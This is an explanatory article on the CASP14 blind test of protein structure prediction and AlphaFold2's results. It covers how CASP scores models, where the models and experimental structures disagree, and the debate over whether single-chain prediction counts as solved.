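# The CASP14 organizers' 2021 overview and its verdict that single-chain protein structure prediction was solved

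## What is CASP, and what did its 2020 round test?

CASP (Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction) is a blind test of methods for computing a protein's three-dimensional structure from its amino acid sequence. It has run every two years since 1994, and its fourteenth round, CASP14, took place in 2020. Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, who organize CASP, reviewed the results in *Critical Assessment of Methods of Protein Structure Prediction (CASP)* (*Proteins*, 2021). They judged the problem solved for single proteins that are ordered, meaning they settle into a definite shape, and credited this mainly to AlphaFold2, a program from the London AI company DeepMind.

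### Sequence and structure

A protein is a chain of amino acids, small molecules that come in about twenty kinds. All amino acids share a common part, and these parts link to form the chain's backbone. Each kind also has its own side group, which sticks out from the backbone and gives the amino acid its chemical character. Biochemists call an amino acid in a chain a residue. Most chains fold into a compact shape, and what a protein can do in the cell depends heavily on that shape.

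Protein sequences are easy to get because they follow from the genes, but structures are hard to get. In *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*, the paper that describes AlphaFold2, Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021) estimated that determining one protein's structure by experiment takes months to years. By their count, experimenters had structures for around 100,000 unique proteins, compared with billions of known sequences.

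The hope that computation could close this gap goes back to the American biochemist Christian Anfinsen. *Studies on the Principles that Govern the Folding of Protein Chains*, his 1972 Nobel lecture, described experiments on ribonuclease, a cow enzyme of 124 residues whose chain is held in place by four sulfur bridges. The eight residues that form these bridges can pair up in 105 ways, only one of which is found in the natural enzyme. When Anfinsen's group let the bridges form while a strong urea solution kept the chain unfolded, they got a scrambled mixture with about 1% of the normal activity, roughly what random pairing would give. They then removed the urea and added a little of a reagent that lets bridges break and re-form. The mixture eventually became a uniform product that they could not distinguish from the natural enzyme, although there was nothing but the chain itself to determine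 the correct pairing.

According to Anfinsen's thermodynamic hypothesis, a protein in its normal surroundings takes the structure that gives the whole system (chain, solvent, salts and so on) the lowest free energy. Its sequence therefore determines its structure in a given environment. Bouatta, Sorger and AlQuraishi (2021), in *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2*, pointed to exceptions such as proteins that stay flexible or disordered, and some viral proteins that are not always in their lowest-energy state.

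Even where the hypothesis holds, it doesn't provide a practical way to find the structure. As of 2021, Bouatta and colleagues noted, simulating the motion of the atoms until the chain folds worked only for small proteins of ten to 80 residues. Most successful methods have instead relied on structures that experimenters had already solved and on the sequences of related proteins.

### The blind procedure

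In the early 1990s, researchers reported rapid advances in protein structure prediction that did not hold up in real use, according to *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction* (Lupas, Pereira and colleagues, 2021). Some of the predictions may have been for proteins whose structures the predictors already knew. In 1994, a group led by John Moult of the University of Maryland set up CASP, a test designed to rule this out.

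The organizers start each round by asking experimental laboratories for proteins whose structures they have just solved, or expect to solve soon, and have not made public. A laboratory can offer a protein through a web form, by email, or by ticking a box when it deposits the structure in the Protein Data Bank (PDB), the public archive. The organizers then post each protein's amino acid sequence. Under CASP14's published rules, they released at most three sequences a day to automatic servers and usually one a day to human teams. Servers had 72 hours to return a model, and human teams usually had three weeks. A team could submit up to five models per protein. Human teams could start from the servers' models, which the organizers released after the servers' deadline.

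Once the experimental structure is available, software scores the models and independent assessors study them. The test is blind on both sides because predictors work without seeing the structure and assessors see only a group number (AlphaFold2 was group 427). CASP's *14th Community Wide Experiment on the Critical Assessment of Techniques* also bars assessors from competing in the part of the experiment that they assess. All models and results become public afterwards.

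The procedure depends on secrecy, but a structure can leak out while predictors are still working on it. *New tools and expanded data analysis capabilities* (Kryshtafovych, Prlic and colleagues, 2007) described an automatic system for tracking newly released structures, and this system led the organizers of the 2006 round to cancel four targets. The CASP14 organizers dropped one target because the PDB already held a structure with an identical sequence.

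### The targets of CASP14

In CASP14, 97 research groups from 19 countries tested 215 methods and submitted more than 67,000 predictions. These covered single chains, protein complexes, the refinement of rough models and a few other categories. Laboratories delivered 52 experimental structures of single proteins or complexes in time. They determined 42 by X-ray crystallography (from the way a crystal scatters X-rays), seven by cryo-electron microscopy (from images of frozen molecules) and three by nuclear magnetic resonance, or NMR (from magnetic signals, usually of molecules in solution).

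Those structures yielded 68 single-chain targets. Kinch, Schaeffer and colleagues (2021) report in *Target classification in the 14th round of the critical assessment* that the organizers released 84 targets. They cancelled 14, nine of them because no structure arrived in time, and set two aside for a separate assessment with NMR data.

The 68 targets then became 96 evaluation units, the items that CASP scores. Many proteins consist of several domains, compact parts that fold independently and can sit at different angles to one another. If a model got two domains right but the angle between them wrong, a score for the whole chain would look poor. Kinch and colleagues split a target if models did better on its domains separately than together, or if related proteins occur in more than one arrangement. An example of the second case is T1024, a transporter that opens alternately to the two sides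 of a membrane. Because of this splitting, the single-chain scores are less informative about how domains fit together, which CASP14 examined separately on ten multidomain targets.

The assessors sorted the units into four classes of difficulty. They based the classes mainly on whether the PDB held the structure of a related protein that could serve as a template, and partly on the average score of the 20 best servers.

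| Class | Help from known structures | Units |
|---|---|---|
| TBM-Easy (template-based modeling) | A clear template | 27 |
| TBM-Hard | A related structure, but harder to find or use | 31 |
| FM/TBM | Only remote structural relatives | 15 |
| FM (free modeling) | No detectable relative | 23 |

Kryshtafovych (2020), in *CASP14 data and statistics*, told the CASP14 conference that the targets were harder than those of previous rounds, so easier targets could not explain a rise in scores.

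### How CASP scores a model

The main score is GDT_TS, short for global distance test, total score. It looks at one backbone atom per residue, the alpha carbon, and asks how close the model places it to its experimental position. CASP's *Results Table HELP* defines it as

GDT_TS = (P1 + P2 + P4 + P8) / 4

where Pn is the percentage of residues within n angstroms of their experimental positions. An angstrom is a ten-billionth of a meter, a little less than the width of a carbon atom. Suppose a model places 78% of its residues within 1 angstrom, 94% within 2, 98% within 4 and all of them within 8. Its GDT_TS is (78 + 94 + 98 + 100) / 4 = 92.5.

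To measure these distances, software must first lay the model over the experimental structure, and the distances depend on the placement. CASP's software searches separately at each cutoff for the placement that brings the most residues within range. *A fully automated benchmarking suite to compare macromolecular complexes* (2025) describes one version of the search. The program aligns a short stretch of the two structures, collects every residue that falls within the cutoff, realigns on those residues, and repeats until the set stops changing. It does this from many starting points and keeps the largest set.

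GDT_TS was more useful to the field than the more familiar measure, RMSD (root mean square deviation), because most models were partly right. RMSD is the square root of the average squared distance across residues, so large errors count heavily. If, after alignment, 95 residues of a 100-residue protein are off by 0.5 angstroms and a loose tail of five is off by 20, the RMSD is √((95 × 0.25 + 5 × 400) / 100), or about 4.5 angstroms, which looks like a bad model. But GDT_TS is 95, because 95% of the residues lie within all four cutoffs. If every residue is instead off by 4.5 angstroms, the RMSD is the same, but GDT_TS falls to 25 because the residues pass only the 8-angstrom cutoff.

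As a rule of thumb, a random model scores between 20 and 30 on GDT_TS, a model above about 50 has the right overall fold, and one above about 75 has many atomic details right, according to the organizers' paper on the previous round, *Critical Assessment of Methods of Protein Structure Prediction (CASP)* (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2019). GDT_TS ignores side groups and gives an error of 0.2 angstroms the same credit as one of 0.9. CASP therefore also computes a stricter variant, with cutoffs of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 angstroms, and separate scores for side groups.

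### Progress before 2020

In the first round, predictions for targets without a known relative were essentially random, according to Lupas and colleagues. The only reliable method was to model a protein on a relative of known structure. Over the next few rounds, better search tools found more distant relatives, and scores rose. Overall progress largely stopped between CASP5 in 2002 and CASP12 in 2016.

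Better use of evolutionary information ended the stall. When two residues touch in the folded protein, a mutation in one often goes along with a mutation in the other. So if researchers line up the sequences of related proteins from many organisms (a sequence alignment), positions that vary together are candidates for contact. But if residue A touches B and B touches C, then A and C will also vary together, even if they are far apart. For years only about 20% of the most confident long-range contact predictions in CASP were correct. Statistical methods that considered all pairs at once separated direct from indirect correlations much better, and the figure reached 47% in CASP12.

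CASP13, in 2018, brought deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers on examples. Several groups treated the table of residue pairs like an image and applied convolutional networks, which had worked well in image recognition. Contact precision rose to 70%. The networks could also estimate distances between residues, whereas earlier methods had predicted only whether residues were in contact. For the hardest targets, the best models' GDT_TS rose from around 40 to above 60, enough for a correct fold but not for correct detail. DeepMind's first AlphaFold had the best overall results, though it produced the best model for only about a third of the targets.

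### How AlphaFold2 works

DeepMind redesigned AlphaFold for 2020, and Kryshtafovych and colleagues list four changes from the 2018 system. AlphaFold2 predicts the position of every atom heavier than hydrogen from a protein's sequence, an alignment of related sequences and, where they exist, templates. Jumper and colleagues first trained a network on structures from the PDB and used it to predict structures for around 350,000 other sequences. They then trained the same design from scratch on a mixture of PDB structures and the high-confidence predictions.

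The first is that the network produces coordinates directly. The 2018 version predicted a range of likely distances for each pair of residues, and a separate procedure then fitted a shape to them. These distances can contradict one another, so that no real structure satisfies them all. In AlphaFold2, a final stage of the network builds the structure. It starts every residue at the same point with the same orientation, then moves and turns them step by step into place. Because a single network goes from sequence to structure, training can adjust all of it to reduce the error in the final coordinates. The network also feeds its output back in as input several times, which improves accuracy markedly.

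The second change replaces convolution with attention, a technique from machine translation. A convolution combines neighboring entries in a table, but residues far apart along a chain may well touch once it folds. Attention lets any element use information from any other, and the network learns which ones matter. AlphaFold2 keeps one table for the alignment and another for pairs of residues, and it passes information between them through 48 successive blocks. A hint in the pair table that two residues are close can therefore change what the network extracts from the alignment, and information from the alignment can change the pair table.

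The third change builds some protein geometry into the network. It treats the backbone atoms of each residue as a small rigid body, which fixes their bond lengths and angles in advance. It also updates the pair table by considering residues in groups of three, because the distances from A to B and from B to C limit the distance from A to C. Jumper and colleagues deliberately let the network break the links between neighboring residues while it works, so that all parts of the chain can improve at once. A penalty late in training encourages proper links, and a final physics-based cleanup enforces them but does not make the structure more accurate.

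The last change is a confidence estimate for each residue, called pLDDT. It predicts lDDT, an accuracy score that measures how well a model preserves the distances between atoms that are close together in the experimental structure. A small extra part of the network learned to predict this score during training, so AlphaFold2 can estimate its own accuracy on a new protein without an experimental structure. The scale runs from 0 to 100, and DeepMind treats values of 90 or more as very high confidence and values below 50 as very low. Jumper and colleagues checked the estimates on 10,795 chains newer than anything in the training data and found a correlation of 0.76 between predicted and actual scores.

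## How accurate were the predictions, and can the numbers be trusted?

### The scores

The most quoted figure from CASP14 is AlphaFold2's median GDT_TS of 92.4. DeepMind published it in its announcement, *AlphaFold*, on 30 November 2020, the first day of the CASP14 conference, along with a median of 87.0 for free modeling targets. Lupas and colleagues, who were among the assessors, repeated the 92.4 in May 2021. The main text of the organizers' overview contains neither median.

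A few poor scores lower the mean but barely affect the median. In *Applying and improving AlphaFold at CASP14*, Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021) reported a mean score of 88.0 over 92 domains, counting only the model they had ranked first for each. If the best of the five submitted models is counted instead, 58 domains scored above 90 and 87 scored above 70.

Kryshtafovych and colleagues plotted the score of the best model from any group for each evaluation unit, arranged the units by difficulty, and drew a trend line through them. The line falls from about 95 for the easiest targets to about 85 for the hardest, compared with just above 60 for the hardest in 2018. About two thirds of the 96 units have a best score above 90.

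Any group could contribute to this line, but nearly all of it comes from AlphaFold2, because another group had a higher GDT_TS on only four targets. On the hardest targets, AlphaFold2 usually scored above 80 and the second-best model below 60, according to Lupas and colleagues. The other groups had also improved a good deal since 2018. Even the automatic servers, a category AlphaFold2 did not enter, were about as good as the best models of 2018.

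Scores varied with the difficulty class, though much less than in earlier rounds. Every TBM-Easy unit had a best model that scored at least 90, and many of these models scored above 95. In the free modeling class, about 30% of units scored above 90 and 75% scored at least 80.

Because almost all the best models were now close to experiment, the organizers could also use RMSD. A GDT_TS of 90 corresponds to an RMSD of about 1.5 angstroms, and 80 to about 2.5. Bouatta and colleagues gave the spread for AlphaFold2's models, first for the alpha carbons and then with the side groups included:

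| Share of targets | RMSD, alpha carbons | RMSD with side groups |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | below 1 Å | below 1.5 Å |
| 50% | below 1.6 Å | below 2.1 Å |
| 75% | below 2.5 Å | below 3 Å |

### What a score of 90 means

The organizers call a model "competitive with experiment" if its GDT_TS is above 90. In DeepMind's announcement, John Moult described this as an informal mark. The organizers explained in their press release, *Artificial intelligence solution to a 50-year-old science challenge could 'revolutionise' medical research* (2020), that differences above 90 are small, of the size expected from experimental errors and from parts of a protein that have more than one low-energy shape.

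Kryshtafovych and colleagues argued that a perfect score of 100 is very unlikely because experimental structures also contain errors and artifacts. They took the limit to be about 90 because the trend lines in previous rounds reached roughly that score for the easiest targets.

This inference is weak. The best models of easy targets in those rounds were adapted copies of known relatives, so the lines may have stopped at 90 because of the methods and not because of the experiments. CASP14 itself suggests as much: if experimental error really limited scores to about 90, the new trend line could not start at 95. Lupas and colleagues and Bouatta and colleagues both put the mark for experimental accuracy at 95. With a median of 92.4, at most about half of AlphaFold2's models can have reached that. (Lupas and colleagues nevertheless described 92.4 as within the range of experimental structures.)

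There is probably no single right threshold for calling a model competitive with experiment, because a high-resolution crystal structure leaves less room for error than a low-resolution one. "Two thirds competitive with experiment" is therefore best read as "two thirds scored above 90". Judging whether the models are as good as experimental structures requires examining the individual disagreements between them and trying to use the models in place of experimental data.

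### Where models and experiments disagree

Before 2020, when a model differed from the experimental structure, the organizers could usually assume the model was wrong. In CASP14 they had to consider that the experiment might be wrong, or that both structures might be correct under different conditions.

The organizers first looked at the resolution of the experimental data, which is the size of the finest detail the data show, so a smaller number is better. The average score of the best models fell as the resolution of the X-ray structures got worse, and it was lowest for cryo-electron microscopy structures, whose resolutions ranged from 2.2 to 3.8 angstroms. Experimental error may therefore account for part of the gap between the models and the experimental structures, especially for scores below 90.

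Hard targets also tend to have poor experimental data. Proteins from well-studied families usually give good crystals and have known relatives that help a predictor. In the easiest class, 90% of the targets came from higher-resolution X-ray data, while most free modeling targets came from low-resolution X-ray data, cryo-electron microscopy or NMR. So the decline from 95 to 85 could mean that AlphaFold2 does slightly worse without known relatives, that the experimental structures of hard targets are less accurate, or both. Kryshtafovych and colleagues concluded that they could not separate the two explanations. That would require a good number of hard targets with excellent data, and CASP14 had few.

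Fowler and Williamson (2022) report in *The accuracy of protein structures in solution determined by AlphaFold and NMR* that five of 93 AlphaFold2 predictions scored below 70. Three were chains from complexes, and the other two were the NMR targets T1027 and T1029.

One of the main signals in NMR appears when two hydrogen atoms are close together, and researchers compute a set of structures that would account for the signals they see. They can therefore test a predicted model against the raw data instead of the published structure. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) did this in *Assessment of prediction methods for protein structures determined by NMR in CASP14*, using a fit score that is 0 for a randomly coiled chain and 1 for the best fit the data allow.

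T1027 is a light-producing enzyme from the marine animal *Gaussia princeps*. AlphaFold2's models scored about 67. In the experimental structure, a helix near the start of the chain sits in a pocket in the protein's core, but in AlphaFold2's models a helix from the end of the chain takes its place. The experimental structures fit the data better (0.64 to 0.68, against at most 0.58 for AlphaFold2), and Fowler and Williamson, using a different method, also found them more accurate. The protein moves a lot, though, and a few signals in the data make sense only with AlphaFold2's arrangement. Huang and colleagues suggested that a small share of the molecules may take that shape, but AlphaFold2 would still have missed the main one.

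By contrast, AlphaFold2's low score on T1029, a protein that a cyanobacterium needs to regulate its biofilms, was largely due to errors in the published structure. AlphaFold2's models scored only about 47 against that structure, but its own fit to the experimental data was 0.27 at best, and more than half of all the models submitted to CASP14 fit the data better. The experimenters had left many signals out of their original analysis. They reanalyzed the data with Huang's team, using AlphaFold2's models as a guide, and produced a new structure with a fit of 0.66 to 0.69. AlphaFold2 scores 89 to 90 against this new structure.

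AlphaFold2's models helped to produce the new structure that is used to support them, so the reasoning could be circular. But the new structure fits the data slightly better than the models do, so it is not just a copy of them. Fowler and Williamson also used a test that didn't depend on the models. It compared how flexible each part of a structure should be with how flexible the NMR measurements indicate it is. By that standard, 51% of the submitted models were better than the best version of the original structure.

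Fowler and Williamson then applied their test to 904 human proteins with both an NMR structure and an AlphaFold2 model. The model was much better in 30% of cases and the NMR structure in only 2%. Several of the exceptions were flexible proteins for which AlphaFold2 had reported low confidence. However, an NMR entry normally contains a set of alternative structures, and if only the best one is counted, the two methods were about equal on average.

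The lowest-scoring chain from a complex, T1047s1, belongs to a bacterial flagellum, the rotating filament that bacteria use to swim. The structure contains 52 copies of protein chains, and part of each copy's fold sits in the corresponding place in its neighbor. Predictors did not know how the chains fit together and modeled one alone, so the organizers did not regard the result as a computational failure. That is reasonable in a test of single chains, but a biologist who wants the protein's shape in the flagellum would still get the wrong answer.

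Crystals can distort proteins in a milder way, because the molecules are packed against one another. Daniel Rigden, the assessor for refinement, examined seven targets whose best models scored between 72 and 93 and differed from experiment only in small regions. Of the 105 residues in these regions, 64 (61%) were close to a neighboring molecule in the crystal. Kryshtafovych and colleagues inferred that the models of such regions are probably closer to the protein's shape in the cell than the crystal structures are. This is plausible but not established, because many surface residues touch a neighbor in any crystal, and the 61% is weak evidence without a comparison figure. Crystal contacts also don't explain the differences at the other 41 residues.

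### Checks on the result

The organizers and assessors discussed the surprisingly good models from group 427 at an online meeting in August 2020, before they knew who the group was. According to Lupas and colleagues, the assessor Nick Grishin remarked that the group was either "close to solving the folding problem or they cheated somehow". The Lupas group was able to test this with a membrane receptor from the microbe *Archaeoglobus fulgidus*, which became target T1100. It had held X-ray data from the receptor for almost a decade but had never managed to determine the structure, so no one could have copied a solved structure.

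Crystallographers call this difficulty the phase problem. Detectors record how bright each spot in a crystal's X-ray pattern is but not the phase of its wave (where the peaks and troughs fall), and researchers need both to work out where the atoms are. In molecular replacement, they use a computer to place a model of the protein in the crystal and take the missing phases from the model. This fails if the model differs too much from the real structure. At a resolution of about 3 angstroms, a typical crystal requires a model of the whole structure with an RMSD below 1 angstrom, according to *Implications of AlphaFold2 for crystallographic phasing by molecular replacement* (McCoy, Sammito and Read, 2022).

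The Lupas group readily solved T1100 with AlphaFold2's models, which scored around 80, compared with around 55 for the next best groups' models. The Lupas group considered the other models poor starting points because they had many local errors, even though their overall shape was right. However, McCoy and colleagues found that several submitted models would have worked. T1100 therefore supports the claim that AlphaFold2's result was genuine more strongly than the claim that only AlphaFold2 could have produced it.

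T1100 was one of several such cases. The organizers gave AlphaFold2's models for seven unsolved targets to the laboratories working on them, which then solved four, three by molecular replacement and one with cryo-electron microscopy. Kryshtafovych, Moult and colleagues describe these cases in *Computational models in the service of X‐ray and cryo‐electron microscopy structure determination*, which they wrote with the experimenters and the AlphaFold2 team. A model also helped correct a finished structure in which the experimenters had matched part of the sequence to the wrong position. The correction depended on which of two proline residues had a bend found in about one proline in 15.

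McCoy and colleagues also tried to solve 34 crystal structures from CASP14 by molecular replacement with AlphaFold2's models. They solved 31 completely and two in part. The only failure was a long helix that pairs with other copies of itself. This result is more persuasive than a count of models above 90 because it doesn't depend on a choice of threshold, but it measures only one use of the models. Molecular replacement can succeed when only part of a model is accurate, and the researchers first removed the parts that AlphaFold2 had marked as unreliable. *The success rate of processed predicted models in molecular replacement* (Keegan, Simpkin and Rigden, 2024) reports a later test on structures that had originally required phases from experiment, in which only 3% could not be solved with AlphaFold2 and other approaches.

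Some of AlphaFold2's performance came from the people running it. DeepMind competed as a human team, so its researchers could intervene. Jumper and colleagues reported that they did so for only a few targets, but in one case it made a large difference. Nine targets were pieces of a single RNA polymerase, an enzyme of 2,180 residues. AlphaFold2's separate predictions of these pieces averaged 67.4. The program had found few related sequences for four of them. The researchers found more by searching with the whole enzyme, but parts of the model collapsed when AlphaFold2 predicted the whole chain at once. They therefore used the better alignments to predict the pieces separately, then used some of the results as templates for the full chain. The submitted models averaged 85.4.

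The team relied on AlphaFold2's confidence scores to choose between versions. During the round, it also trained the network on longer stretches of protein, and the program then averaged 86.5 on the same pieces without help. So the published scores are a fair guide to what the finished program can do, although the version used at the start of the round would have scored lower.

CASP also requires every model to include an estimate of the error in each atom's position, and checks how accurate those estimates are. AlphaFold2's estimates for the alpha carbons scored an average of 0.91, where 1 is perfect. Some of the worst estimates were for targets with doubtful experimental structures, such as the NMR targets. Kryshtafovych and colleagues therefore suggested that a mismatch between estimated and measured error could indicate a problem with the experiment.

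Outside programs were much worse at identifying AlphaFold's good models. During the pandemic, CASP participants predicted the structures of ten proteins from SARS-CoV-2, the virus that causes Covid-19, and ran many programs that estimate a model's accuracy. Experimenters later determined two of these structures. AlphaFold's models were by far the most accurate, but only one of the programs had ranked an AlphaFold model first, and only for one protein. Many such programs favor models that resemble the others, so they tend to underrate an unusually good one.

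### Disclosure and replication

Other scientists could not examine the method at first. CASP expects conference speakers to describe their methods in as much detail as a published paper, but DeepMind did not do so. In its announcement, DeepMind promised a peer-reviewed paper "in due course". Six months later, Lupas and colleagues could explain AlphaFold2 only "to the extent revealed". DeepMind published the full method and released its code in the summer of 2021, before the organizers' overview appeared.

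Kryshtafovych and colleagues acknowledged that the delay was controversial. They said that CASP cannot in practice force participants to release code, and that a company works under different constraints from a university. They also doubted that the delay did much harm. After CASP13, DeepMind took many months to publish full details of the first AlphaFold and had not released its code by the conference, yet other groups had overtaken that system by 2020. This answers the complaint that secrecy slowed the field, but outsiders still could not check how the new method worked when the organizers announced a solution.

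The blind test had already shown that the predicted structures were accurate, regardless of the method used. But outsiders had no evidence that the approach would work for other groups, and it was unclear whether a university group could afford it. DeepMind said training took a few weeks on hardware roughly equal to 100 to 200 graphics processors, which it called modest by the standards of large AI models.

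David Baker's group at the University of Washington, which had placed second in CASP14, built a program called RoseTTAFold using ideas that DeepMind had outlined at the conference. The organizers described its accuracy as similar to AlphaFold2's. In *Accurate prediction of protein structures and interactions using a 3-track neural network*, the group reported using RoseTTAFold's models to solve four sets of crystal data that molecular replacement with known structures had failed to solve. RoseTTAFold was not tested blind on the CASP14 targets, so this work did not repeat the CASP14 test, but it showed that the advance did not depend on DeepMind's staff or code.

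### Who paid for CASP

At the time of CASP14, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) paid part of CASP's operating costs. Its grant record, *Center for Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction*, lists $638,701 awarded for the 2020 fiscal year to the University of California, Davis, which hosts CASP's Prediction Center. In their overview, the organizers declared no conflicts of interest. DeepMind later made a one-time gift of money to CASP, which the health news outlet STAT reported in July 2025, almost four years after the organizers published their verdict.

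## In what sense was the single-chain problem solved?

### The wording of the verdict

The organizers' wording of their verdict varied. In CASP's November 2020 press release, Kryshtafovych described the problem as "largely solved for single proteins". In the overview's discussion section, he and his colleagues wrote that the problem of computing structures to atomic accuracy "is solved, at least for single, ordered, proteins", and a few paragraphs later they called AlphaFold2 "an almost complete solution". *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology* (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2026), which reviews the 2024 round, CASP16, again uses "largely solved". That wording fits the CASP14 results best, since about a third of the evaluation units had no model above 90.

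The verdict also depends on how accurate a solution has to be. The organizers wrote that the 2018 results, which gave the right overall fold for most targets, had already solved the problem "as classically defined". But the abstract of the same paper presents the CASP14 results as the solution to the classical problem. The advance in 2020 was near-atomic accuracy.

The term "protein folding problem" is also ambiguous. *Structural Biology in the AlphaFold Era*, a 2025 review, follows the biophysicist Ken Dill and colleagues in separating three questions: which forces favor the final structure, how a chain reaches it so quickly, and how to compute it from the sequence. CASP tests only the last.

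The organizers added that this was "probably the first solution of a serious scientific problem by artificial intelligence". Lupas and colleagues went further and suspected that the problem may have been too hard for the human mind. They pointed out that the networks needed data that had taken decades of experimental work and billions of dollars of public money to produce.

Moore and colleagues disputed the word "solved" in their 2022 *Science* piece, *The protein-folding problem: Not yet solved*. In their overview, the organizers had already replied to three objections.

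### Dependence on related sequences

AlphaFold2 normally works from an alignment of related sequences, but "a folding protein does not know the sequence of its relatives", as Kryshtafovych and colleagues put it. On this view, the program solves an easier problem than the natural one, in which a protein folds from its own sequence alone.

The organizers plotted the best score for each free modeling target against the depth of its alignment, which is the number of distinct sequences relative to the protein's length. Scores fell clearly as alignments got shallower in 2016 and 2018, but not in 2020. The organizers acknowledged that DeepMind, using a much larger benchmark, had found that accuracy still depended on depth for alignments of fewer than 30 sequences. Accuracy for these alignments varied widely, but very few models were badly wrong, and some were highly accurate with only one sequence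 available. The organizers concluded that the method works for single sequences if the goal is only to get the fold right.

The CASP14 plot is limited evidence because the free modeling class had only 23 units. It could easily fail to show a dependence that appears only for the shallowest alignments, which is where DeepMind found one. Alignments also mattered within CASP14, where AlphaFold2's team improved its models of the RNA polymerase partly by finding more related sequences.

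The protein language model ESMFold predicts a structure without an alignment for each new protein, as *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) describes. But according to *AI for Biologists* (2026), such models find contacts from correlated mutations, the same signal that an alignment provides. They learn this signal during training, from very large collections of protein sequences.

These models also did worse in blind tests. In *Tertiary structure assessment at CASP15*, Simpkin, Mesdaghi and colleagues (2023) ranked the best group that relied only on a language model 74th of 118 in the 2022 round. They saw no sign of the advantage that the models' developers had claimed on proteins with few relatives. The hardest targets typically had few relatives, and many of the top groups did well on them by searching more databases and trying different alignments.

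By 2024, accuracy seemed to depend only slightly on alignment depth, but CASP16 had very few targets with shallow alignments. AlphaFold3, which DeepMind released that year, beat an AlphaFold2 server by more than 10 points on seven targets, three of them viral proteins. The organizers suggested that AlphaFold3 may rely less on a good alignment.

The question was still open in 2026. In May, the Biohub institute in California released ESMFold2, which is also based on a language model, along with 1.1 billion predicted structures. In *New protein-folding AI vastly expands on Alphafold's efforts* (Callaway and Naddaf, 2026), the computational biologist Martin Steinegger said his biggest question was how well the new model handles proteins very different from known ones. His team had found that the first ESMFold was not especially good at predicting unusual structures.

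*Dream-Folding-Bench* (Zheng et al., 2026) tested 12 general-purpose coding agents on predicting CASP16 structures without specialized neural networks. The best agent, running Claude Fable 5.2, averaged a GDT_TS of 56.9 when it could search sequence and structure databases. Without them it averaged 24.1, about the same as a random model. The difference shows how much of a prediction's accuracy can come from known proteins, though it does not show how AlphaFold works.

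Lupas and colleagues dismissed the objection as semantics. Yet they called the problem solved for most folded proteins "provided the program has access to the protein sequence and structure databases". This condition is a minor limitation for biologists, because most proteins of interest have known relatives. It matters more for a viral protein with few relatives, and for the claim that the program needs only the sequence.

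### How a protein folds

AlphaFold2 outputs a finished structure and does not simulate how the chain folds into it. Some scientists think a solution to the folding problem must include that process, partly because of an argument that the American molecular biologist Cyrus Levinthal made in 1968.

If each residue in a chain of 100 can take just three shapes, the chain has 3¹⁰⁰ possible shapes, or about 5 × 10⁴⁷. At ten trillion shapes per second, trying them all would take more than 10²⁷ years, but many real proteins fold in under a second. Levinthal concluded that a chain must follow a specific pathway. If he was right, the sequence has to encode that pathway as well as the final structure, and AlphaFold2 predicts only the structure.

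Kryshtafovych and colleagues called this argument fallacious. It assumes a blind search, but a protein's free energy falls progressively as it folds, which favors partly correct shapes over wrong ones. In the extreme case, if each residue could reach its correct shape independently and then keep it, the chain would need at most 300 trials. Real residues affect one another, but a weaker bias can still shorten the search enormously. Limits on how neighboring parts of the chain can bend also rule out many shapes. The organizers' most concrete evidence was the large number of artificial proteins that fold although nobody designed a folding pathway for them.

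This is a good answer to Levinthal, because if a sequence does not need to encode a special route, a method can predict structures without modeling one. But the designed proteins are weaker evidence about natural ones. Carlos Outeiral, a reviewer of the AlphaFold2 paper, explains in the 2026 essay *Coevolution took us here, but it's not enough* that designers favor idealized folds with smooth energy landscapes.

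The reply also leaves open how proteins fold. Even if no special pathway is necessary, each protein still folds in some order and at some speed, and AlphaFold2's final structure shows neither. *Determinants of Protein Folding Pathways*, a review from May 2026, treats structure prediction as largely addressed and the folding process as the question the field is now turning to.

In *Current structure predictors are not learning the physics of protein folding*, Outeiral, Nissley and Deane (2022) looked for traces of the folding process in eight prediction programs, including AlphaFold2 and RoseTTAFold. They compared the intermediate structures that the programs produce on the way to an answer with experimental data on folding pathways. The intermediates contained some information about the pathways, but predicted them less well than a trivial classifier based on features such as chain length.

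Later work is more favorable to AlphaFold2. *Neural spectroscopy of AlphaFold2 reveals encoded protein conformational landscapes* (Mehta, 2026) reports that Chang and Perez ran AlphaFold2 without alignments or templates and got intermediate structures consistent with folding experiments. Mehta weakened and slightly smoothed the trained weights in more and more of the network's 48 blocks while predicting the structure of ubiquitin, a small and thoroughly studied protein. The contacts in the predicted structure broke in the same order as when chemicals unfold the real protein. Random changes of the same size produced only broken chains.

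This suggests that the network has learned which parts of ubiquitin are more stable. But the parts need not form in the reverse of the order in which they come loose, and Mehta made no claim about the order of folding. Ubiquitin was also the only protein in the study for which the method reproduced known behavior well, and Mehta used alignments with far fewer sequences than usual to make the network's weights matter more.

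*Predicting protein structures at any folding stage from sequence* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, November 2026) presented FoldScape, a network built to model the folding process itself. The user specifies what fraction of the final contacts should be in place, and FoldScape generates shapes for that stage. Across the range of folding stages, it covered a median of 72% of the possibilities, compared with 5% for repeated runs of AlphaFold3.

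However, coverage measures how widely the shapes spread, not whether real proteins pass through them. FoldScape was trained on about a million simulated shapes. Some of the simulations build the final structure's contacts into the forces from the start, and others pull the chain apart by its ends. The network can therefore reproduce the simulations' assumptions about folding.

### What the network has learned

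The third objection is that nobody knows what AlphaFold2 is doing, so its success does not explain the physics. Kryshtafovych and colleagues replied that it must be doing more than recognizing patterns, because at this level of accuracy there are vastly more possible arrangements of atoms than the PDB contains. They compared the network to a force field, which is a set of equations that gives the energy of any arrangement of atoms, including ones nobody has observed. But they did not think it had learned a force field in the usual sense, and gave an example from CASP14.

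Two of the free modeling targets had binding sites for zinc, and another target held two hemes, which are iron-containing groups. AlphaFold2 modeled the surrounding protein accurately, although its calculation included neither zinc nor heme. A force field applied to the protein alone would omit the forces between the protein and its ligand, which often help hold a binding site in shape. The network had presumably learned from PDB structures what occupied binding sites look like. This is useful because biologists often want the occupied shape, but it means that AlphaFold2 can predict the right structure without accounting for all the forces that produce it.

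In his 2026 essay, Outeiral argued that the AlphaFold models appear to have learned physics but have "largely learned protein genealogy". He noted that designed proteins complicate this view, because they have no evolutionary relatives, yet AlphaFold2 predicts their structures so well that designers use it to check their work. To explain this, he divided prediction into searching for plausible structures and scoring them to find the most stable one. In his account, the alignment of related sequences mainly helps with the search. Designed proteins make the search easy, so the program can rely on its scoring, which acts like a learned energy function and is far better than earlier hand-built ones.

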